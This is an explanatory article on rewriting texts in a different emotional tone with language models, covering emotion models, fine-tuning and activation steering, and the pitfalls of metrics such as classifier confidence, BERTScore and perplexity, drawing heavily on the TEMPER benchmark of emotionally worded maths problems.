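# Controlling the emotional tone of text rewritten by language models

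## What an emotional rewrite is and what it has to keep

An emotional rewrite is a new version of a text that keeps the content but changes the emotional tone. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce such rewrites on request, and researchers have also trained models specifically for this task. The *target emotion* is the one the new version should express.

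Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, a study of emotionally worded reasoning problems, give a simple case. A company makes 5,000 chocolate bars a day and sells them all at $2 apiece, and the pupil has to work out its income over two weeks. Their model turned this exercise into a sad one:

| Content of the exercise | Wording in the sad version |
|---|---|
| 5,000 bars a day | "in one lonely day, it can only manage to make 5000 bars" |
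| $2 a bar | "a mere $2" |
| two weeks | "over two long, weary weeks" |

The words "lonely", "only manage to", "mere" and "long, weary" make the exercise sad, and removing them leaves it intact. The content is the day, the 5,000 bars, the $2, the two weeks and the question about money. Changing any of the figures would change the answer, which is $140,000. Tone and content are not always this easy to separate. "Mere" and "only" comment on the numbers here, but in an exercise about a bag that holds only red marbles, "only" would be part of the mathematics.

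### Intensity, fidelity and fluency

*Intensity* is how strongly the target emotion comes through. *Fidelity* is how fully the rewrite keeps the original's facts, numbers, relations and question. *Fluency* is how grammatical, coherent and free of repetition the text is, whatever its meaning. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) describes the same division, under slightly different names, as traditional for all rewriting that changes style. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) also uses this division.

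A rewrite can fail on one of the three and pass on the others. Here are three invented versions of the chocolate exercise:

- "A company makes 5,000 chocolate bars a day and sells each for $2. What does it earn in two weeks?" This is correct and readable, and nobody would call it sad. It fails on intensity.
- "In one lonely week the company manages only 5,000 bars, each worth a mere $2. What will two weary weeks bring in?" Every number has survived, but the day has become a week and the answer drops to $20,000. It fails on fidelity.
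- "Sad the company, each day 5,000 bars lonely makes, mere $2 each sells, two weeks weary how much earns?" A patient reader can still get to $140,000. It fails on fluency.

Fidelity errors are the easiest to miss because the text still reads well. In another exercise used by Dokme and colleagues, a girl has five boxes of 50 marbles and gets 20 more from a friend. The sad version kept all three numbers but described each box as "still empty". Human annotators judged the two versions equivalent, while a language model acting as judge caught the error. The error probably arose because a gift of marbles is a happy event, and a model that has to make it sad tends to write about loss.

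Pauli and colleagues measured how closely human ratings of the three qualities move together in several older collections of rewrites. They used a correlation, which is 1 when two ratings rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when one rises as the other falls. The correlation between strength of style and preservation of content ranged from 0.71, in a collection of simplified sentences, to −0.34, in one where systems switched sentences between positive and negative sentiment. They suggest that a good rewrite tends to be good at everything, which raises the correlation, while a large change of style tends to damage content, which lowers it. Switching sentiment is the closest of these tasks to emotional rewriting, so emotional rewrites may also lose content as the style gets stronger. However, the negative figure comes from a single collection, and switching a verdict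 from good to bad changes part of the meaning by design.

People can also disagree about what counts as content. Pauli and colleagues took a plain headline about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president and wrote two positive versions. One deliberately introduces an error by replacing the Brazilian president with the first lady. The other, meant to be faithful, has the presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch", which is strictly a new claim about how the lunch went. A news agency editor might well cut it, while a teacher would accept similar embellishment in an arithmetic exercise as long as the answer didn't change.

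### Uses

Rewrites of fiction have the least need to stay faithful to the original. *EmoArc* (Amin, Özdemir and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing tool that displays the emotions in each sentence of a story as a set of bars. The writer drags a bar up or down, and a language model rewrites the sentence to match. In the paper's example, the writer cuts sadness from 79% to 31% and raises surprise from 0% to 63%, and the model changes "a strange kind of strength" to "an unexpected flicker of strength". The model also adds that the characters did not know they had this strength, a new fact that the novelist is free to keep or undo. Of the 24 people who tried the tool, 83% preferred it to a plain editor and to a version that showed the bars without rewriting. Participants also reported a weaker sense of authorship when using it.

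Softening hostile messages is more delicate, since the sender's complaint has to survive. In an early attempt, *Emotion and Sentiment Guided Paraphrasing*, Xie and Agrawal (2023) tried to lower an emotion by a step, such as from anger to annoyance, without changing the sender's view. They trained three language models of the time on pairs of paraphrases, each preceded by a label such as "anger to disappointment". The examples show how easily softening can change the meaning. In one pair, "angry to learn" becomes "upset to learn", but the anger belongs to a person in the sentence, so softening it changes a reported fact. The same paraphrase also swaps the half-brother's name with the name in brackets after it. Rewriting can also change emotion unintentionally. In *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026), hateful and toxic posts were rewritten in formal, casual, inspirational and humorous styles,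 and each style changed the emotion that a classifier assigned to some of the posts.

Rewrites for test sets have the strictest requirements, because a rewrite that changes a problem's correct answer spoils the test. Dokme and colleagues built 5,400 emotional versions of 900 mathematics and science problems to find out whether a *solver*, a model that answers the rewritten problem, does worse when only the tone changes. They also trained their models to do the reverse, *neutralization*, which is rewriting an emotional text in a neutral tone.

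### Two ways of describing emotion

To ask for an emotion one has to name it, and the studies do so either with categories or with scales.

The most common categories go back to the psychologist Paul Ekman. His *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992) held that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise are separate states that differ in expression and probably also in causes and physiology. Each is a family of related states. For example, he and a colleague had described more than 60 facial expressions of anger, all with lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. Ekman once believed that a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough to describe emotions, but he gave that up when certain facial expressions appeared to be universal.

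His best evidence concerned faces, and he conceded that it was weaker for surprise. It doesn't show that the emotions in written English fall into the same six categories. Dokme and colleagues, who write "joy" for enjoyment, call the six a pragmatic choice that suits the available emotion classifiers. Amin and colleagues, and Xie and Agrawal, use a finer list that separates anger from annoyance. Its 28 labels come from GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled by emotion.

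The other approach places each emotion at a point on three scales, usually abbreviated VAD. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, explains them with pairs of words:

- *Valence* runs from unpleasant to pleasant. "Banquet" has more of it than "funeral".
- *Arousal* runs from passive to active. "Nervous" has more of it than "lazy".
- *Dominance* runs from powerless to in control. "Fight" has more of it than "delicate".

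For his lexicon, Mohammad had several people rate each word or phrase from −3 to 3 on every scale, then averaged the ratings and converted them to a range from −1 to 1. The raters agreed closely. When he split them at random into halves, the averages from each half correlated at 0.96 or higher on all three scales. Whole emotions can also be given coordinates on these scales. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) puts contentment at 0.75, 0.22 and 0.564, and sadness at −0.896, −0.424 and −0.672, which makes sadness unpleasant, subdued and powerless. The third scale separates pairs such as anger and fear. Both are unpleasant and agitated, but anger goes with control and fear with the lack of it.

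Some papers, including *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State*, describe arousal as "intensity", but arousal is different from how strongly a rewrite expresses an emotion. Sadness is on the passive side of the arousal scale, so a rewrite can be intensely sad and very low in arousal.

### How a language model produces a rewrite

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) gives the example of the opening "Thanks for all the", after which the model assigns some probability to "fish" and some to every other token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A sad rewrite therefore has to make "lonely" more probable after "in one" while keeping "5000" close to certain where the number of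 bars belongs.

The calculation runs through a stack of *layers*. Llama 3.1-8B, the model from Meta that Dokme and colleagues trained for most of their rewriting, has 32 of them. At each layer the model represents every token by a list of numbers, the token's *hidden state*, which in this model is 4,096 numbers long. A layer does not replace the list. It computes a correction and adds it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + output of the layer

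The *residual stream* is the running total that passes up through a model's layers, and the layers communicate through it. The concept is central to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the models that *Talking Heads* examines, earlier layers write information to small regions of the stream and later layers read it from there, so a change made halfway up can affect every layer above.

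Emotions such as sadness and joy can each be linked to a *direction* in these numbers, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) derives such directions from 211,225 labelled texts and finds them arranged roughly in a circle by valence and arousal. At least inside a model, the emotion categories and the valence and arousal scales seem to describe the same layout.

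What a layer computes depends on its *weights*, the model's stored numbers, billions of them in all. Training sets them. The model predicts the next token in a great many texts, a *loss* measures how far off it was, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*. For a single token it is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

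and the program averages this over all tokens. Suppose the training text continues with "lonely" and the model had given that word a probability of 0.001. The loss is 6.9. At a probability of 0.2 it falls to 1.6, and at 1 it would be zero.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised collection, such as pairs of neutral and sad exercises. Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use *low-rank adapters* (LoRA). This method keeps the original table of weights, W, fixed and trains only two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA, with BA scaled by a constant. With adapters 16 numbers wide, the size Dokme and colleagues chose, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights requires training about 131,000 new numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than one per cent as many.

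### Where one can push

Beyond the wording of the request, there are two places to intervene.

The first way to control emotion is through the model's weights. Cross-entropy treats "weary" and "5000" the same way, as tokens to predict, and has no separate term for sadness. Researchers can add an *auxiliary loss*, which is an extra penalty for missing the target emotion or changing the meaning. A multiplier, the *loss weight* λ, sets how much this penalty counts relative to cross-entropy. Whoever trains the model fixes λ before training ends, so changing it afterward requires retraining.

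The second is the hidden states. *Steering* leaves the weights alone and changes the residual stream while the model is writing, either with a small trained module or by adding an *emotion vector*, one of the directions described above. The size of the change is the *steering strength* α, which the user can set for each request. But a change applied at every token to make "lonely" more likely also shifts the hidden states from which the model has to produce "5000".

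## How to score emotion, content and fluency, and reject bad rewrites

Emotion, content and fluency need separate scores. Automatic measures are cheap enough to run on thousands of rewrites, while people and *judge models* (language models that score or compare texts) cost more and are often used on only a sample. Every measure misses something, so a filter for bad rewrites has to combine several.

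### Emotion

Most studies score emotion with a *classifier*, a small model that reads a text and divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of emotions. Dokme and colleagues use a public classifier built on the language model DistilRoBERTa. Its seven labels are Ekman's six emotions and "neutral".

The simplest score is the *label*, the emotion with the highest probability. It doesn't measure intensity, so a faintly sad text and a despairing one both count as "sadness". The Emotion Drift Index in *From Notepad AI to Social Media* has the same problem because it gives each label a fixed point on the valence, arousal and dominance scales and measures the distance between the original's point and the rewrite's. The study counts annoyance as anger, so toning a furious post down to an annoyed one produces a drift of zero, even though the project aimed to soften hostile posts. *From Rational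 Answers to Emotional Resonance* (2025) uses a cruder score, the share of sentences that a classifier calls "emotional" rather than "neutral" or "emotionless". A joyful rewrite would score well even if the target was grief.

*Classifier confidence* is the probability that the classifier gives to the target emotion. Dokme and colleagues use it as a stand-in for intensity because it varies continuously. Strictly, it measures how sure the classifier is, so a mild but unmistakably sad sentence can score high on sadness, and a sentence that mixes intense rage and disgust can score low on anger. When Dokme and colleagues sorted their rewrites by confidence, the lowest tenth scored below 0.105. With seven labels, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/7, or about 0.143, so the classifier had given all of these rewrites a label other than the target emotion.

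*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* compared these scores with human ratings of the style change. On English sentences that models had switched between positive and negative sentiment, the label and the confidence each correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, while GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.92. On toxic sentences that models had cleaned up, the correlations were 0.36 for the label, 0.39 for the confidence and 0.74 for GPT-4. The choice of judge matters a lot, since Llama-3.1 8B reached only 0.16 and 0.20 on the same two tasks. Neither task required distinguishing six emotions, which is harder.

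Human ratings are noisy too. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated texts from a steered model on six emotions, each on a scale from 0 to 7. Reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings barely depend on the text. For every emotion except surprise, it ranged from 0.24 (sadness) to 0.43 (disgust) for a single rater, and from 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten. For surprise, it was only 0.28 even with ten raters. One person's rating of a rewrite is therefore unreliable, but the average of ten is usable for most emotions.

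The separate scales also show when steering toward one emotion raises others, which a single label would hide. Readers saw more disgust and sadness, as well as more anger, in text steered toward anger.

### The human evaluation in TEMPER

Dokme and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for three tasks. Three workers handled each item, and the majority decided the result.

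| Task | Items | Workers | What the workers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion detection | 140 | 23 | Chose one of seven labels for a text |
| Emotional richness | 42 | 102 | Rated five rewrites of an exercise from 1 to 10 and ranked them |
| Mathematical equivalence | 140 | 338 | Compared original and rewrite: same, different or unsure |

For emotion detection they report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.613. This statistic corrects agreement for luck:

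κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If workers used all seven labels equally often, chance agreement would be 1/7, and a kappa of 0.613 would mean that two workers agreed on about two texts in three. Agreement in this range is usually called "substantial".

The majority of workers picked the intended emotion for 106 of 122 texts (86.9%). There were originally 140 texts, but ten produced no majority and another eight dropped out when the researchers combined the answers. Counting the ten split votes as misses would lower the figure to 80%. The 122 texts also included twenty neutral ones, all of which the workers recognized. The table compares the workers with Claude Haiku 4.5, the Anthropic model that served as judge.

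| Target emotion | Recognized by workers | Recognized by the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 11 of 20 | 24 of 50 |
| Disgust | 17 of 18 | 50 of 50 |
| Fear | 13 of 17 | 47 of 50 |
| Joy | 18 of 18 | 50 of 50 |
| Neutral | 20 of 20 | 49 of 50 |
| Sadness | 19 of 20 | 50 of 50 |
| Surprise | 8 of 9 | 45 of 50 |

Accuracy is lowest for anger, at 55% for the workers and 48% for the judge. Dokme and colleagues attribute this to confusion with disgust. The judge's errors fit that explanation, since 22 of its 26 wrong answers were "disgust", but only three of the workers' nine were. The workers' other wrong answers were spread over fear, joy, neutral and surprise. In one angry exercise about a girl who makes TikTok videos, words such as "ridiculous" and "stupid" led both the workers and the judge to answer "disgust". In another, about points in a game, the workers saw no emotion.

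The DistilRoBERTa classifier has the same problem with anger. As Diallo and colleagues steered a model harder toward anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. A low anger score may therefore be a classifier error rather than a failure of the rewriter.

The five rewriters compared received average richness ratings between 5.87 and 6.12 out of 10. Workers and the judge ranked the five in the same order, but this is not strong evidence of agreement, because the average ratings were very close and the rewriter with the highest average came second in the workers' ranking.

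### Scoring a rewriter with its own teacher

Four of these five rewriters were trained to match the outputs of an *emotion teacher*, a frozen copy of the DistilRoBERTa classifier with a new final stage. Dokme and colleagues use the same teacher to score the rewriters, and all five get 98% or more. This is circular, because a rewriter can score well either by expressing more sadness or by picking up whatever the teacher mistakes for sadness. At very high loss weights, the teacher still detected the target emotion in nearly every rewrite, even though the exercises had badly deteriorated.

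The circularity probably matters little at the low loss weights used for the benchmark. The fifth rewriter was trained on cross-entropy alone, without the teacher, and still scored 99.1%. Workers recognized the emotion in 83.3% of its texts, compared with 79.2% to 95.7% for the other four, but each figure is based on fewer than 30 texts.

The training data also overlap, which is a second problem. The rewriters learned from emotional exercises that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote on request. The teacher's new stage learned from 72,000 emotional maths texts, apparently of the same kind. The workers and the teacher disagreed about 15 texts, and the teacher's label matched the target in 14 of them. Dokme and colleagues take this as support for the teacher, but the target is only the emotion that the rewriter was supposed to express. The teacher may have learned to recognise how a language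 model writes when asked for anger, while readers may still see disgust in the text. If the aim is to affect readers, the score should take their judgement into account.

The confidence score has a similar weakness. It comes from the original classifier, and the teacher works from that classifier's hidden states, so the score and the teacher can share mistakes. Dokme and colleagues call the score independent because the original classifier produces it without the new stage.

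A better check uses a classifier that had no part in training. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) applied the same DistilRoBERTa classifier, which the steering did not depend on, to text from steered models and found the expected shift in 37 of 40 pairs. An independent classifier can still be inaccurate, and Diallo and colleagues cite a reported accuracy of 66% for this one. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) reports that two sentiment classifiers can give the same system very different scores and even rank a set of systems differently, especially if a classifier was trained on a single dataset. It makes sense to use more than one classifier and to have people rate a sample.

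People can also compare texts in pairs, which avoids having to define what a score such as 6 out of 10 means. In *Reading with Intent* (2025), an earlier study of emotional rewriting, people compared texts that a model had rewritten to express another emotion and then rewritten back to the original one. They judged which version better recovered the facts and, separately, which better recovered the emotion.

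### Content

*BERTScore* compares two texts token by token, using a language model's hidden states. For every token in one text, the program looks for the token in the other with the most similar hidden state. It measures this by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In its simplest form the score is the average of these best matches:

BERTScore = average over tokens w of [highest cosine similarity between w and any token in the other text]

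BERTScore treats a number like any other word. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a score of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20%. An increase of 4% scores closer to one of 40% (0.976) than to one of 3.56% (0.964), because "4" and "40" look alike and the program splits "3.56" into three tokens. In their tests, BERTScore often distinguished a small change from a large one within a single sentence. But when they altered the numbers by fixed rules and compared pairs across different sentences, it picked the pair with the smaller numerical change only 48% of the time, no better than chance.

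The results in TEMPER show that BERTScore is a poor measure of whether a rewrite preserves arithmetic. The five trained rewriters score between 0.906 and 0.913. Llama-70B, a larger model without that training, scores 0.909, yet it kept the numbers and quantity words intact in only 85% of its rewrites.

*Sentence-embedding similarity* is the cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, where each embedding compresses a whole text into one list of numbers. It tends to reflect the topic, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out, and it can stay high when one text negates the other. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one raises it to 0.98. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "Evidence of tumour" and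 "No evidence of tumour" score between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the embedding model.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 models on numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), numbers that share digits often get more similar embeddings than numbers that are close in value.

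A more basic objection to similarity scores is that a good emotional rewrite is supposed to differ from the original. Pauli and colleagues tested this. For each source sentence, they made one version that changed the style strongly but kept the content, and another that changed the style less but added a deliberate factual error. Similarity scores tend to be higher for the second. The table shows how well three measures correlated with human ratings of content, first on outputs from existing systems and then on this test set.

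| Measure | Existing outputs | Test set with deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On the part of the test set that changes sentiment, BERTScore dropped to −0.38 and embedding similarity to −0.50, so both tended to give higher scores to the versions that people considered less faithful. The judge stayed at 0.80 because it was given the expected change of style and could disregard it. The test set is deliberately hard, and on ordinary outputs a judge doesn't always do better than the other metrics. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* found 0.42 for GPT-4 and 0.54 for embedding similarity on English sentiment rewrites, but GPT-4 did better on detoxified text.

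Dokme and colleagues make use of BERTScore's weakness. From several rewrites that have already passed a separate content check, they pick the one with the lowest BERTScore, on the theory that its tone has changed most. This only works because of the earlier check.

For exercises, Dokme and colleagues use a more direct test called *math value preservation*, which checks that all numbers and quantity words from the original, such as "each", "twice" and "half", appear in the rewrite. The test ignores how the numbers relate to each other. In their example, "3 apples per basket" becomes "3 baskets of apples", which keeps the 3 but changes the meaning.

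The remaining check is to ask people whether the two versions are equivalent. In TEMPER, a majority of workers answered "same" for each of the 140 pairs, and 98.3% of individual answers were "same". The exercise with the empty marble boxes gives some reason to doubt this perfect result. The original answer is 5 × 50 + 20 = 270. In the sad version, the girl, Maddison, "once had" 5 full boxes that are now empty, so the answer is 20 at most. The automatic check passes this rewrite because the 5, the 50, the 20 and the word "each" are all still there. The workers passed it too, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it.

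Haiku also raises false alarms. In another exercise, a bag of flour is divided into 8 portions of 2 kilograms, and the question is how much flour was in three bags. In the surprised version, the bag is "magically split", and the question is how much was in three bags before the "splitting spell" began. Haiku flagged the jump from one bag to three, but the original makes the same jump, and the answer is 48 kilograms in both. When building a test set, a false alarm is less harmful than a missed error because it only removes a good rewrite. But false alarms inflate the error rate when it is calculated from the judge's verdicts. In a further run with higher loss weights, a second judge, GPT-4o, overturned about 54% of Haiku's flags.

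### Fluency

The standard automatic measure is *perplexity*, which comes straight from cross-entropy:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, though researchers take low perplexity as a sign of fluency. A perplexity of 14 means that, on average, predicting the next token was as hard as choosing among 14 equally likely ones. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* found that perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, correlated only weakly with human fluency ratings of English rewrites, at 0.13 for sentiment and 0.06 for detoxification. The correlations were higher with GPT-4 as the judge, at 0.43 for sentiment but still only 0.16 for detoxification.

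Dokme and colleagues rewrote their exercises in several other styles and had GPT-4o-mini rate, from 1 to 5, how plausibly a real person might send the text to an AI assistant.

| Version | Perplexity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.62 | 3.30 |
| Emotional | 23.02 | 2.88 |
| Archaic | 22.99 | 2.15 |
| Bureaucratic | 8.09 | 1.02 |

Legalistic prose is highly predictable, so it has low perplexity, but almost nobody would write a maths question that way. The emotional versions have high perplexity partly because "lonely" is an unusual word for a day of chocolate production. A filter that rejected high-perplexity text would therefore remove many good emotional rewrites along with the garbled ones. Naturalness isn't quite the same as fluency either, since a grammatical text can be odd to send to a chatbot.

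Ratings of fluency depend heavily on the instructions. Diallo and colleagues asked people to rate "comprehensibility" without defining it, and suspect that some judged the grammar and others how difficult the content was. The model they used as a judge was given a definition, but it had also written the texts. Its instructions included "an angry cup of coffee" as an example of nonsense. A judge that applies this example strictly might mark down a "lonely bar" of chocolate, even though a sad rewrite needs phrases like that.

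### A filter for bad rewrites

Dokme and colleagues combine the cheap and the expensive checks in a fixed order:

1. The rewriter produces a version at a *temperature* of 0.7. Temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens, so a higher value gives more varied text and more risk. For neutralization the starting value is 0.3.
2. A program checks that every number and quantity word is present and that the rewrite does not give away the solution. The last check is less odd than it seems: one model that they had trained on other emotional texts solved an exercise instead of rewriting it.
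3. If the rewrite fails, the program tries again with the temperature cut by 30%, for up to three attempts in all. An emotional rewrite goes from 0.7 to 0.49 and then to about 0.34.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 compares the surviving rewrite with the original and flags any change of meaning.
5. People review the flagged cases, and a version from one of the other rewriters replaces each bad one.

Retries seem to add little for a well-trained rewriter. The four rewriters that had a teacher kept all numbers and quantity words in 97.3% to 98.7% of cases with a single attempt, and in 98.1% to 98.9% with up to three attempts on a different sample. The later stages matter more when the rewriter is weaker. A rewriter based on the Mistral model passed the number check almost 99% of the time, but the meaning comparison removed 40.9% of the pairs from the Mistral rewriters. Each pair consists of an emotional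 rewrite and its neutralization, and these rewriters were poor at neutralizing.

For the main rewriters, Dokme and colleagues report altered content in 0.8% to 1.4% of emotional rewrites and 2.0% to 3.0% of neutralizations after filtering. These are probably the cases that the filter caught and replaced, because the paper elsewhere gives about 1% as the error rate of the raw output. The wording, however, suggests errors that remain in the benchmark. A separate audit of 2,400 emotional rewrites found three doubtful cases, or 0.12%.

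In both the filter and the audit, Haiku checks the rewrites first, and people review only those it flags. Reviewers can restore a good rewrite that Haiku flagged by mistake, but they never see a bad one that it missed. At least one of the paper's examples looks like such a miss. Emily scores 16 points in the first round of a game and 33 in the second, then loses 48, which leaves her with 1. The sad version describes "a brief surge to 33 points in the second" round. A reader can easily take 33 as her running total, which would leave her with −15 after the loss. Dokme and colleagues present this exercise as a case where emotional wording alone caused a solver to get the wrong answer.

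## Choosing between prompting, training and steering

The simplest way to get an emotional rewrite is to prompt a model for one. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which specifies an emotion and an intensity, such as 3/5, and requires the factual content to stay strictly the same. The model may return a text unchanged if it is too short or neutral to carry any emotion. Training and steering need more data and more access to the model.

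| | Prompting | Training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | None, or a few examples | Usually thousands of examples | Usually a set of contrasting texts |
| Access | Any model, including online services | The model's weights | The hidden states while the model runs |
| To change the intensity | Reword the request | Retrain with a new loss weight, or train once on texts labelled by intensity | Change α |

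Dokme and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to turn 10,000 exercises into 126,000 training pairs. Each rewriter then took about 16 hours to train on one graphics processor.

### Reaching the target emotion

Dokme and colleagues also tested prompting on the 900 problems of their benchmark. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 two examples per emotion (*few-shot* prompting) and asked for an intensity of 1/5, 3/5 or 5/5. The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier detected the target emotion. For the prompted models, it gives the result at whichever intensity worked best.

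| Target emotion | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | DeepSeek-V3, prompted | Trained with the emotion teacher | Trained on cross-entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18.6 | 30.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Joy | 39.7 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sadness | 80.8 | 62.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Fear | 78.2 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Disgust | 95.7 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Surprise | 82.6 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Mean | 65.9 | 75.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 |

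The real gap is probably smaller. According to the paper, the scores come from the original DistilRoBERTa classifier. But that classifier gave about a tenth or more of the benchmark's rewrites a label other than the target, so it is very unlikely to have found the target emotion in 99.5% of them. The trained rewriters' figures look more like scores from the emotion teacher, which rates them much higher. In a separate test scored by the teacher, Llama-70B reached 95% without training.

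The training data came from DeepSeek-V3, which is another reason for doubt. If DeepSeek-V3 missed anger 70% of the time, a model trained on its texts should not reach 98% on the same scale. Either the scoring differed, or the prompt that produced the training data works far better than the few-shot prompt. Human readers also recognized anger in only 55% of the trained rewriters' angry texts, as the previous section described.

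Training seems to make the rewritten text convey the intended emotion more reliably, at least for a small model. The auxiliary loss apparently doesn't contribute to this, since the rewriter trained without it scores just as well.

### Keeping the content

Untrained models damage the exercises more often. Llama-8B kept all numbers and quantity words in 73% of its rewrites and Llama-70B in 85%, compared with 98% to 99% for the trained rewriters. One exercise describes a classroom with 30 boys, three times as many girls, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys, which makes 123 children. In the paper's examples of disgusted versions, the untrained models fail in different ways:

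- Llama-70B leaves out the nongendered children, which changes the answer to 120, and adds a note about which words the task requires.
- Llama-8B adds commentary ("I mean, I don't even want to know") and starts to go through the problem again after the question.
- A Llama-8B that Dokme and colleagues had trained on emotional passages without mathematics solves the exercise, which gives away the answer, and drops the question.

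A stronger model with a more careful prompt makes far fewer errors. Dokme and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the prompt that had produced their training data, which included rules such as keeping all numbers and not solving the problem. Two judge models then checked 2,400 of its rewrites and 2,400 from the trained rewriters. They found errors in 0.71% of DeepSeek's rewrites and 0.12% of the trained rewriters'. With a shorter prompt, DeepSeek's error rate was 1.04%.

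The counts are 17 errors against three. People who checked them confirmed 13 of the 17 and considered all three in the other set borderline. DeepSeek's errors also follow patterns. It replaced 1/8 with a half, turned "7 more than" into "twice plus 7", and reversed facts to suit a negative emotion, such as saying somebody "earned nothing". One exercise had errors in all six emotions, so the 17 errors involve at most 12 exercises.

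The trained rewriters' advantage probably also depends on filtering, since about 1% of their raw output contains errors. Prompting a good model and checking the results thoroughly may therefore be nearly as accurate.

### Keeping the speaker's tone

People who ask a model to clean up an angry message often want to remove the insults but keep the anger. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, gives the example of a customer complaining about a slow delivery. An overly polite rewrite makes the complaint sound like a suggestion, so the service agent misunderstands it.

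ToxiRewriteCN is a collection of 1,556 offensive Chinese texts with rewrites that keep the speaker's tone. A prompted model, Qwen-Max, wrote the first drafts. Annotators considered 1,567 of the drafts worth keeping. They accepted 482 of these unchanged and corrected the other 1,085.

Wang and colleagues then gave the same instructions, without examples, to 17 models. A classifier sorted the results into "toxic", "polite" and "neutral", where neutral means that the insults are gone but the tone remains. Here are four of the models:

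| Model | Neutral | Polite | Still toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 14.6% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.8% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 43.4% | 21.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 56.8% | 4.8% | 38.5% |

Leftover toxicity was more common than excessive politeness in 16 of the 17 models. Wang and colleagues emphasize excessive politeness, which is also a real problem. The two are connected. GPT-o1, for example, produced the fewest polite rewrites and nearly the most toxic ones. People preferred the rewrite that kept the tone over the polite one in 79 of 100 pairs.

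A flatter tone can also be the goal. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to tone down sensational texts. One mode only replaces the sensational words. A calmer mode also adds a sentence of background, which helps the reader but brings in facts that weren't in the original.

### Steering compared with instructions

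*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with steering on six emotions. Llama-3-8B answered questions such as "How do you define art?", and a classifier checked whether each answer expressed the target emotion. Answers did so 69.3% of the time with an instruction in words, 52.7% with the best of five methods for steering hidden states, and 4.3% with neither.

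They had tuned the steering strength for the highest success at an acceptable level of fluency, so a higher strength would not have fixed the method. One of their sad answers about art was still readable at a strength of 0.4, but at 0.6 it fell into a loop about "a sense of grief that is a sense of sorrow".

The most successful methods changed the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a hidden state. InstABoost, the method that Guardieiro and colleagues propose, adds a constant B to the attention score of every token in the instruction:

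attention weight ∝ e^(score + B)

A method tested by Guardieiro and colleagues multiplies the influence of the instruction by e^B relative to the rest of the prompt, and it raised the success rate to 88.0%. SpotLight, an older method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of the attention, reached 92.7%, but at high settings its answers expressed sadness and ignored the question. In a rewriting task, the rest of the prompt is the text to be rewritten, including any numbers in it, so too much attention to "make it sad" could make the rewrite less faithful to the original. Guardieiro and colleagues did not test rewriting.

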